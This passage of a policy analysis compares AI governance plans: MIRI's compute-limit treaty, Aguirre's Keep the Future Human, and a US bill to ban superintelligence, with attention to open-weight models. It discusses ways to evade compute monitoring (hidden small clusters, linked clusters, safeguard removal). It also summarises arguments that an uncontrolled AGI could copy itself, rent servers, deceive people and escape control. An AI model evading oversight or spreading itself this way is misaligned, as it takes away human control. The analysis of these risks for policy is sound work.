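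Most small general-purpose models would need this permission. A run of 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with one billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and developers now use far more text than that. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. For the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights and can run on a phone, this works out to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the Monitored Threshold. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a similar model for Portuguese would need signatures from American and Chinese inspectors.

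Anyone may do a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the technical body. Scher and colleagues say that models trained at this scale have so far appeared harmless.

### Moving chips to monitored sites

A government can't check compliance with a limit on total compute without knowing where the chips are. The November agreement therefore covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule applies to chips of any make, converted into H100-equivalents by speed. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have very fast connections or work on the same job. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

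Scher and colleagues chose the number by calculating how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each threshold, dividing compute by speed as in Miotti's breakout time. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, and the calculation assumes that training achieves half of this. Sixteen chips can then do about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would take them to the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the Monitored Threshold in secret. Reaching the Strict Threshold this way would be impractical.

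An appendix gives the same calculation for other sizes, with a timetable for finding the clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
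| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last steps of this timetable don't fit the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit. The appendix is more realistic about how hard that would be. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips by its size and heat, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to detect. To find these, authorities would rely on sales records, whistleblowers, payments to owners who come forward and undercover operations against smugglers.

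Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if they accepted monitoring, while a university or company with a few dozen chips would send them to a monitored site and use them over the internet. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. They could watch the power use or repeat a sample of the declared jobs. They could also insist on slow cables between the chips, which would hinder training more than inference because training requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones.

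Someone could still try to link many small clusters over the internet. Legally they would count as one cluster once they worked on the same job, but inspectors would be unlikely to notice. This is one reason the agreement also restricts research on decentralised training.

### Restrictions on research and its publication

A ceiling on compute limits capability only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, a capability level that takes compute C to reach now would take C ÷ 3^t after t years.

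DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount of training compute. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, roughly 15 months of progress (ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years) would bring a model as capable as R1 under the ceiling. If the trend has held since R1's release in January 2025, developers could have matched it with a permitted run from about April 2026. This estimate is rough because the threefold figure is an average and R1 owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning. But a treaty signed today would permit considerably more capable models than the same treaty would have in early 2025, and three more years of progress at that rate would make a permitted run equivalent to one using 27 times as much compute today.

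The chip rule would weaken at the same rate. To keep the same degree of control, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The technical body would have time to lower the thresholds during a steady decline, but a jump might come without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that neither the training limits nor the chip rule would stop it.

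The agreement therefore restricts research on four things: major improvements in training general-purpose AI, decentralised training methods that would escape monitoring, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort projects into "Controlled" research, which may continue under supervision, and "Banned" research. Governments may not support banned research in any form, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it.

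The ban on publication would change how open developers work. DeepSeek and others often release their weights with a paper explaining their methods, and rivals copy what works. Under the agreement, a developer might be free to publish its weights but not a new training method. This restriction would rarely matter for approved models, since the whitelist already excludes new techniques. It is more likely to matter below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks the method in advance. An amateur who stumbled on a much more efficient way to train a small model would be expected to report it privately, and publishing weights that revealed the method could itself count as sharing banned research.

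Scher and colleagues look mainly to nuclear secrecy for precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

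American and Chinese officials would start enforcement by interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The September treaty would also have tracked researchers' "whereabouts". Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Monitoring that many people looks manageable when they work for closed companies. Open models spread the relevant skills much more widely, and Scher and colleagues note that Hugging Face alone had eight million users in April 2025. Most of them will never discover anything important, but a government can't interview them all to find out who might. Scher and colleagues accept that small groups working on new kinds of AI with ordinary computers would be even harder to detect.

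The research ban would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, and the compute ceiling depends on it. To check whether the ban was working, the technical body would test models from approved training runs. If models kept improving at the same level of compute, the body would know that research was continuing despite the ban and could lower the thresholds.

### Exceptions for narrow applications

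The agreement leaves considerable room for narrow models. The technical body may exempt activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exemption can allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for runs between the two thresholds. The technical body's director must judge the activity safe, and either the United States or China can veto the exemption. In the September treaty, exemptions needed approval from two-thirds of the council.

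Many narrow models would not need an exemption, but the largest scientific models would. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so developers could train a similar model without telling anyone. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the ceiling, so permission to train a successor would depend on the director's judgement.

Article VIII permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and specialised robotics, provided that it doesn't advance general abilities. That condition could be hard to apply, because a team that builds a better medical model may find a training method that also works for chatbots. The technical body's research division would decide such cases.

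### Publishing the weights of an approved model

None of the agreement's fifteen articles covers the release of weights. Scher and colleagues discuss open weights in a note and an appendix, without creating a rule for new models. In the note, which is on the training limits, they say governments can't feasibly stop people from using models that developers have already released. In the appendix, on steps governments could take now, they suggest that Washington and Beijing agree on standards for open models and their testing, to reduce the risk of biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

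Scher and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026, with the same thresholds and nothing new on releasing weights. MIRI's May 2026 summary covers all fifteen articles and includes no rule on releasing weights.

Suppose the Brazilian university hands over its code and data, both sets of inspectors approve, and it trains its general-purpose model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The technical body may ask for a copy of the finished model and test it. After that, nothing in the text appears to stop the university from putting the weights on Hugging Face. Under Article XIII, governments get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees, which also implies that the owner decides who may have it.

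Anyone could then run the model on a gaming computer, outside the monitored sites. They could also fine-tune it with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the technical body, and abliteration takes far less. The definition of a training run leaves it unclear whether successive runs by different people count toward one total. If they don't, users could together put much more training into a published model than any one of them could legally do in a single run.

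The United States or China could probably block a release in advance. Their inspectors may withhold approval, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons, so they could insist that a developer keep its weights private. The draft's more general clauses are a weaker basis for blocking a release. Governments must not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but it would be odd to apply this to a model that passed every check in the same agreement. Whether small open models remained available would therefore depend on how the two governments used an approval power that the text hardly describes.

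The omission makes sense because Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, and if every model below the ceiling is harmless, it doesn't matter who has the weights. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be far more intrusive.

MIRI doesn't claim to know where the dangerous level is. It describes its numbers as guesses and gives the technical body several ways to correct them. The body's director can lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if there is a security risk, and the body can pause a whole class of training runs. These measures would not affect a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The agreement also doesn't require developers to wait for the technical body's tests before publishing a model, because the tests are meant to help set future thresholds. Requiring a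 short wait before publication would close much of this gap without changing any of the limits.

The gap has become more serious because the best open models are now considerably stronger than in August 2025, when the authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If that judgement no longer holds, the agreement would need controls on inference, which a government can apply in a monitored data centre but not on a private computer. The May agenda raised the concern that a halt becomes harder as models that help with AI research spread, and this concern would then apply to small open models too.

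### Political will, authoritarian risk and cost

Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign their agreement. They expect this to change if leaders understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. MIRI adds that many policies lack political support until they suddenly gain it, and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public concern could change minds quickly.

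They also propose to work up to limits on training in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of major training runs. The limits would come only after both sides had tested ways to verify them.

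The staged approach reasonably answers the complaint that the full agreement is too ambitious, since the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. It does less to explain why either country would take the later steps. The argument from extinction would persuade only leaders who accept the 10% figure, or something near it. Acting alone would achieve little, by the authors' estimate. An American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years.

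Other governments would also find global enforcement the hardest part to accept. The agreement begins with sanctions and visa bans but allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, including against countries that never signed. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Because the agreement presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt at superintelligence, a government that let a company train an open model the size of DeepSeek-R1 could in principle face the same measures as one secretly building something far more dangerous. Any response would have to be "necessary and proportionate", which ought to rule out an attack in that case.

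On authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. Their main reply is that the present course is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the danger of abuse.

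Earlier in the year, two of the same authors, Barnett and Scher, had been less sure that a halt compared so well. They rated the risk of bad "lock-in", such as a permanent global dictatorship, as medium for both a halt and a lightly regulated world like today's, and as high only for the American national project. They do expect light regulation to give way to something else as AI becomes more important to national security, which partly reconciles the two views. Still, the November reply compares the agreement only with a world in which someone builds superintelligence, and a critic could ask whether a less intrusive plan would prevent that too. Users of open models have a particular reason to ask, because under the agreement only those approved by the two governments would control the most capable new AI.

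Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money, though they don't estimate how much. They argue that other fields, such as the nuclear industry, accept strict rules for far smaller dangers. They say they could have proposed something harsher, such as destroying the world's AI chips, which would force a cheating country to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding its industry before it could attempt superintelligence. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

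## Keep the Future Human and its compute caps and liability rules

In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and using liability and safety standards to control most AI below that cap. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute but presents the essay as his own view, which he calls compatible with the institute's official position. The essay does not propose a general ban on open release, and its compute caps would leave many current open models lawful. For the most capable general-purpose models, however, the liability rules would make publishing weights very risky, and the safety standards would probably rule it out.

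Aguirre had been revising the essay since November 2023. An early draft used placeholder letters for its two limits, one on training compute and one on inference speed. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed 10^26 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s. The second figure is roughly the computing speed GPT-4 needed to process text as fast as a person. The March 2025 version raised the training limit tenfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and the inference limit ten-thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP/s. The inference limit probably rose more because reasoning models, which do much more computing before they answer, had appeared in between. Aguirre estimated that OpenAI's o3 would need around 10^20 FLOP/s to solve abstract puzzles at human speed.

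### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He calls anything beyond that superintelligence. No single person could meet this standard for AGI.

Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting with little human oversight, generality means handling a wide range of tasks, including ones the developer never trained the system to do, and intelligence means skill at those tasks. When he wrote, only humans had all three, but AI companies were trying hard to build machines that did.

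His main argument is that autonomy and control conflict, because control depends on human input and autonomy means doing without it. In Clearer Thinking's *AI*, a July 2025 interview, he asked the host to imagine supervising a worker who thinks and acts a thousand times faster than the host does. If the host told the worker to invent a fusion reactor, the worker would have to wait hours or days for an answer to each question about its size or design. Even a loyal worker would soon start making those decisions alone.

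Systems that lack one of the three properties are easier to manage. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions has to return to its user, who can correct it. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A personal assistant can be general and fairly autonomous if it isn't intelligent enough to do much damage.

In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre calls these alternatives Tool AI and argues that they could provide almost everything people want from AGI. AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and scientists could have many more tools like it. Developers could also combine AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can follow, with no single component coming close to AGI. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback. But he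 argues that humanity could still build AGI later if someone found a way to control it, whereas it might never recover from building it too early. This argument will be less persuasive to people who are already ill.

The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that users might easily turn a very capable general system into an autonomous one.

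### Compute reporting and the two caps

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes compute reporting, compute caps, stronger liability, and tiered safety standards. He wants the caps to prevent superintelligence, but he doesn't expect them to stop AGI unless governments set them quite low. Otherwise, the liability rules and safety standards would have to stop it.

| Training compute | Inference rate | H100s at that rate | What happens at this level |
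|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | Developers must report models above either figure |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | about 10,000 | Highest level at which low compute could exempt a model from strict liability |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 100,000 | Governments prohibit anything above either figure |

*Keep the Future Human* proposes that compute reporting begin with well-documented quarterly estimates. Later, each model output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the compute behind it. The caps would be hard limits, and Aguirre set the training cap above the compute used to train any system that existed when he wrote.

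Keep the Future Human sketches in its appendixes how governments could introduce the caps, a process it calls a "gate closure". The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Read literally, the last group is small, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. The US government would also urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, US regulators would register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers would have to add controls to their hardware. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers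 found a way to guarantee safety.

Aguirre argues that enforcement would involve only a handful of large companies and leave most computer users alone. A top consumer graphics card from the time of his 2024 draft does about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, so it would need nearly 100,000 years to reach the training cap. But like MIRI's ceiling, the caps would weaken as algorithms improved. He cites a study of image recognition which found that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years, a run at the cap would match one that takes about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP today. Aguirre concedes that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure, and that governments would then have to judge models by their risks or abilities.

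### How distillation makes a small model count as a large one

Developers usually report only the compute they spent on their own training runs. Aguirre's method, in Keep the Future Human, also counts every earlier computation that, with a different result, could have changed the model's output. If another AI wrote some of the training data, the compute used to train that AI counts too. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

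Fine-tuning therefore adds to the total of the original model and never starts a new count. For distillation, the sum is

distilled model's total = its own training + its teacher's total + the compute used to produce the teacher's examples.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher has 500 billion weights and writes a trillion tokens of worked examples. At about two operations per weight for each token, this takes 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a student model with 10 billion weights on those examples, which takes 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The student's total is

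2 × 10^26 + 10^24 + 6 × 10^22 ≈ 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

The student model would run on a gaming computer, and its own training took less than a hundredth of the compute at which ControlAI would require a licence. Under Aguirre's accounting, however, its training compute is slightly higher than its teacher's. The company would have to report it and couldn't use low compute as a defence against strict liability.

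A cap that ignored distillation would be easy to get around. But the method overstates what the student has gained, because it counts all of the teacher's training compute even if the student learned from only a few thousand examples.

The difference would affect open developers, because many of them use distillation. The largest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 was built on a Meta model with 70 billion weights. By the rule of thumb, Meta's model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues estimated for R1 brings the total to about 10^25, the reporting threshold.

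Text from the web would cause more trouble because chatbots now write much of it. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that one computation influenced another unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. If regulators applied that rule literally, a model trained on a large crawl of the web could inherit the totals of most major chatbots and exceed the cap whatever its own size. His simpler approximations avoid this by using the ordinary figure for a model trained on human-created data. Regulators would still have to decide how much AI-written text a dataset can contain before that approximation stops being fair.

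### Strict liability and the ways to avoid it

Under the usual American rule, someone harmed by a company has to show that the company was at fault, for instance through carelessness. Under strict liability, they only have to show that its product or activity caused the harm. Keep the Future Human compares AGI to wild animals and the transport of explosives, to which the law already applies this standard. Its proposal would treat creating or operating a system with all three dangerous properties as an "abnormally dangerous" activity.

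Liability would also be joint and several, which means that each responsible party is liable for the full damages and they have to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose one company trains such a system, a second adapts it, a third hosts it, and a court awards $50 million for the harm it does. The victims could collect the whole sum from the first company, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. If the second were bankrupt and the third had disappeared, the first would pay everything.

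Aguirre thinks ordinary liability would fail for AI because nobody fully understands how the systems work and many parties help build them, which makes fault hard to trace. He also expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies. He therefore proposes making executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop dangerous training or inference.

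A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any of several safe harbours, which Keep the Future Human defines roughly as follows:

- **Low compute:** the developer trains and operates the model below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.
- **Weak:** the model performs below human experts at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** the developer designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
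- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Guaranteed safe:** the developer can prove that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

To claim the low-compute safe harbour, a developer would need only credible estimates of the model's total training compute and highest inference rate. For the other safe harbours, the developer would write a safety case, which a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve. Aguirre hopes this would steer companies towards safer designs without regulators having to specify every detail. He also thinks a legislature could clarify liability quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

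The threat of liability might not deter a company that expects AGI to make it enormously rich, and no court can collect more than the company and its executives own. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public. He wants liability rules in place early, with regulation to follow.

### Safety tiers before training and before deployment

The fourth measure would sort systems into five risk tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4, by how many of the three properties they have in strong form. Only the top tier depends on compute.

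| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depending on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
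| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus requirements such as a permanent off switch and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In Aguirre's own examples, GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence, so both belong in RT-1. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several games, counts as strong in both and would be in RT-2. A game-playing program would thus need more paperwork than GPT-4, which suggests that the tiers need a separate measure of the damage a system could do. Aguirre partly recognizes this, since he would move an expert virology model to a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

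The tiers resemble ControlAI's licences, but they allow more kinds of system and spread the decisions among national authorities. Aguirre says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as more centralised and based more on prohibition. He expects that plan to need even more political will than his own.

### Publishing the weights under these rules

The compute caps would do little to stop open release. Keep the Future Human describes them as compatible with decentralised AI because they limit hardware use regardless of who holds a model. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is far below the training cap. It would also fall below the highest possible threshold for the low-compute safe harbour, provided its training data didn't come from a larger model. As far as the caps and liability rules go, its developer would have to report it but could otherwise publish it under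 ordinary liability.

Even a modest open model would be awkward to fit into the low-compute safe harbour, because the developer has to estimate the highest rate at which the model will run. A closed company knows how many chips it assigns to a model, but an open developer can only guess how many other people will use. It could argue that almost nobody will devote 10,000 H100s to a single copy, and a regulator might well accept that. Other people could also push a model over the training threshold by fine-tuning it. If someone raised a published model's training compute from 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to just above 10^26, the new version would lose its safe harbour, and a court would have to decide whether the original developer shared the liability.

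Above that threshold, the developer of an open model strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm the model did. The rule covers those who create, provide or host a model but not end users. If a stranger removed the safeguards and used the model in a crime, the victims would naturally sue the developer, the easiest party to find and probably the richest. Under ordinary American product liability law, a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that someone substantially changed the product after it left the factory. Aguirre doesn't settle whether that defence would survive. Courts might discount the defence because fine-tuning is such a predictable use of open weights.

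A closed company can also charge customers enough to cover its legal risk, but an open developer earns nothing from most copies of its model. Even without a ban, few companies would openly release an autonomous expert-level model under these liability rules.

The other safe harbours would be hard for such a developer to use. A passive model qualifies only if it stays passive after modest modification, and users regularly connect open models to tools that let the models act. A guarantee that a model is controllable would have to hold on other people's machines. Open narrow models would fare much better, because a protein model stays narrow no matter who downloads it.

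The liability rules would cover some foreign models that ControlAI's licences might miss. If a Chinese developer released a model with all three properties, an American court might never get the developer to pay damages, but an American company that hosted the model would also be liable. Someone who ran the model at home might count as an end user and avoid the stricter rule.

The safety tiers would be a greater obstacle for the strongest models, because they apply regardless of training compute and Aguirre wants licences to prevent release until a developer has shown that a system is safe. In RT-2, national authorities must approve the safety case "wherever the model can be used". The developer of a closed model can start with one country and block users elsewhere, but people can use a published model anywhere, so its developer would need approval from every country that had adopted the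 rules. In RT-3, the developer must also provide an off switch that nobody can remove and show that the model resists malicious use, and no current technique can do either once the weights are public. The leading open models of 2026 may already belong in one of these tiers, since they are general and can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Hardware that can switch a model off

Aguirre would build a permanent off switch into AI chips, something an open developer can't do with a model's weights. Apple can already lock a stolen iPhone remotely because the hardware holds a secret cryptographic key and accepts only approved software. Keep the Future Human would apply similar technology to AI chips under the control of a "governor", which by default is the company that sells them.

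The governor would license a chip to do a certain amount of training or inference, after which the user would need new permission. If each allowance were small, the governor could stop a model quickly by declining to renew the allowance. Chips could also block connections to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The governor could check a chip's location by timing the chip's reply to a signed message. A chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than about 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel there and back faster than light.

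Several governors could share this power. In the arrangement that Aguirre described in 2024, a computation needs permission from N out of M governors, so M − N + 1 of them can stop it by refusing. If three of five governors must give permission, for example, any three can stop the computation. Sharing the power would make it harder for a single company or government to abuse it, but Aguirre concedes that people would still object on grounds of privacy and surveillance.

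Hardware licences would give authorities some control over an open model after its release, which neither the developer nor a court could otherwise have. But Aguirre suggests limiting oversight to measurements of chip activity, with no access to data or models. Authorities could then cut off a suspicious cluster, but they might not know which model it was running. To switch off one open model everywhere, they would need chips that identify the software running on them, which would be considerably more intrusive.

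The size threshold matters even more. In the gate closure appendix, clusters need regular permission if they are capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. A model as large as Kimi K3 fits on around 35 H100s, so many organisations could run it without a governor's permission, unless regulators lowered the threshold or used the "stronger requirements" that Aguirre would phase in later. The system would not cover older chips that lack the necessary features.

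### Aguirre's position on open models

Keep the Future Human says in a footnote to its safety rules that there should be "no exemption from safety criteria for open-weight models". It also says regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can, which means assessing a published model by what it could do after fine-tuning.

The Tool AI chapter of Keep the Future Human goes further, calling for strong restrictions on what developers can release publicly, like those on details of nuclear technology and explosives. The restrictions would cover powerful tools as well as AGI, and are meant to keep AI from helping people make chemical weapons or similar things. Aguirre expects every AI capability to spread eventually and wants to slow that spread until society has better defences. He doesn't say at what level the restrictions would begin.

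Aguirre takes seriously the argument that open models keep a few companies from gaining too much power, but he doubts they would. He notes that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. That is true of desktops and phones, but Linux, which is open, runs most of the world's web servers, and Google's Android is built on it. Open software has given many companies a cheap base to build on without ending the dominance of the largest ones, and open models could do the same. Aguirre would rather spread power through publicly owned AI, nonprofit developers, payments to the people whose data trains the models, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Most of these would take years to build, while people can download open models now.

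Aguirre later distinguished more clearly between today's models and AGI. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said that open release had "basically been fine for the most part, up until now". He thought that releasing an autonomous, expert-level general system would be disastrous, but that nobody knew at what point between today's models and such a system the danger would begin. He worried that developers would pass that point before anyone noticed.

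A month later, Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, argued in detail against releasing AGI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had promised in 2024 to build AGI and make it open source, and DeepSeek representatives had announced a similar goal. Users had already stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. He argued that AGI without safeguards could give criminals and rogue states the expertise of top weapons scientists. It could also earn money, rent servers, copy itself and improve its own design, spreading like an invasive species in a habitat with no natural defences.

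He answered the objection that defenders would have AGI too by saying that the United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, so they would gain less than their enemies. That argument holds for rich governments, but a small country or a hospital has no such experts and might gain a good deal from an open defensive system. His argument about systems that pursue their own goals is stronger, because it doesn't depend on who downloads them.

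The same essay argues that theft, leaks or escape by the AI itself could lead to the same outcome. If AGI would spread anyway, a ban on open release would only delay the problem. Aguirre concludes that nobody should build AGI until they can definitely keep it under control. He continues this argument in *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The series argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, supported by liability and limits on access.

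## The US bill to ban superintelligence and the law on publishing weights

All three earlier plans set their firmest limits by training compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would instead ban AI systems based on what they can do. It would cover possessing a forbidden system as well as building or deploying one, so it could apply to people who publish, host or download weights. A law like this would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

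### What the bill would ban and what it would pause

The bill's main provision is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

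Sanders and Casar wrote the summary before they introduced the bill, and the wording may have changed. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the first kind of system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability and does not mention matching it. The difference matters because a system that only matched people would be closer to what most researchers call AGI.

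A second ban covers systems that might be steps toward superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A single trait makes a system illegal, even if a company uses the system only internally.

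The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. A board would give the department scientific and technical advice. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

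The penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. They apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

### Prospects in Congress and a narrower ban

The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and has little chance in the current Congress, which Republicans control. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by that date lapses, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

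*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Some people who share the sponsors' worries have not endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants a more measured approach. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023. He objects to a permanent ban that the United States would adopt alone.

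In November, Casar called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But as Reason notes, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

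The narrower ban's effect on open models would depend on the definition Congress chose. If Congress reused the first precursor trait, the ban would cover any model capable of greatly speeding up AI research, and publishing such a model's weights would be illegal. Congress could instead ban running a self-improvement process without human involvement. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, considers this kind of closed loop an easier target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He thinks AI can safely take on many research tasks as long as people oversee the overall process.

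A ban on the closed loop would leave the weights themselves legal. To enforce the ban, the government would have to find anyone who downloaded a model and set up such a loop, which would be hard if they used a small cluster. But a serious attempt would probably include large training runs, which need data centres that authorities can inspect.

### Judging a model by its abilities

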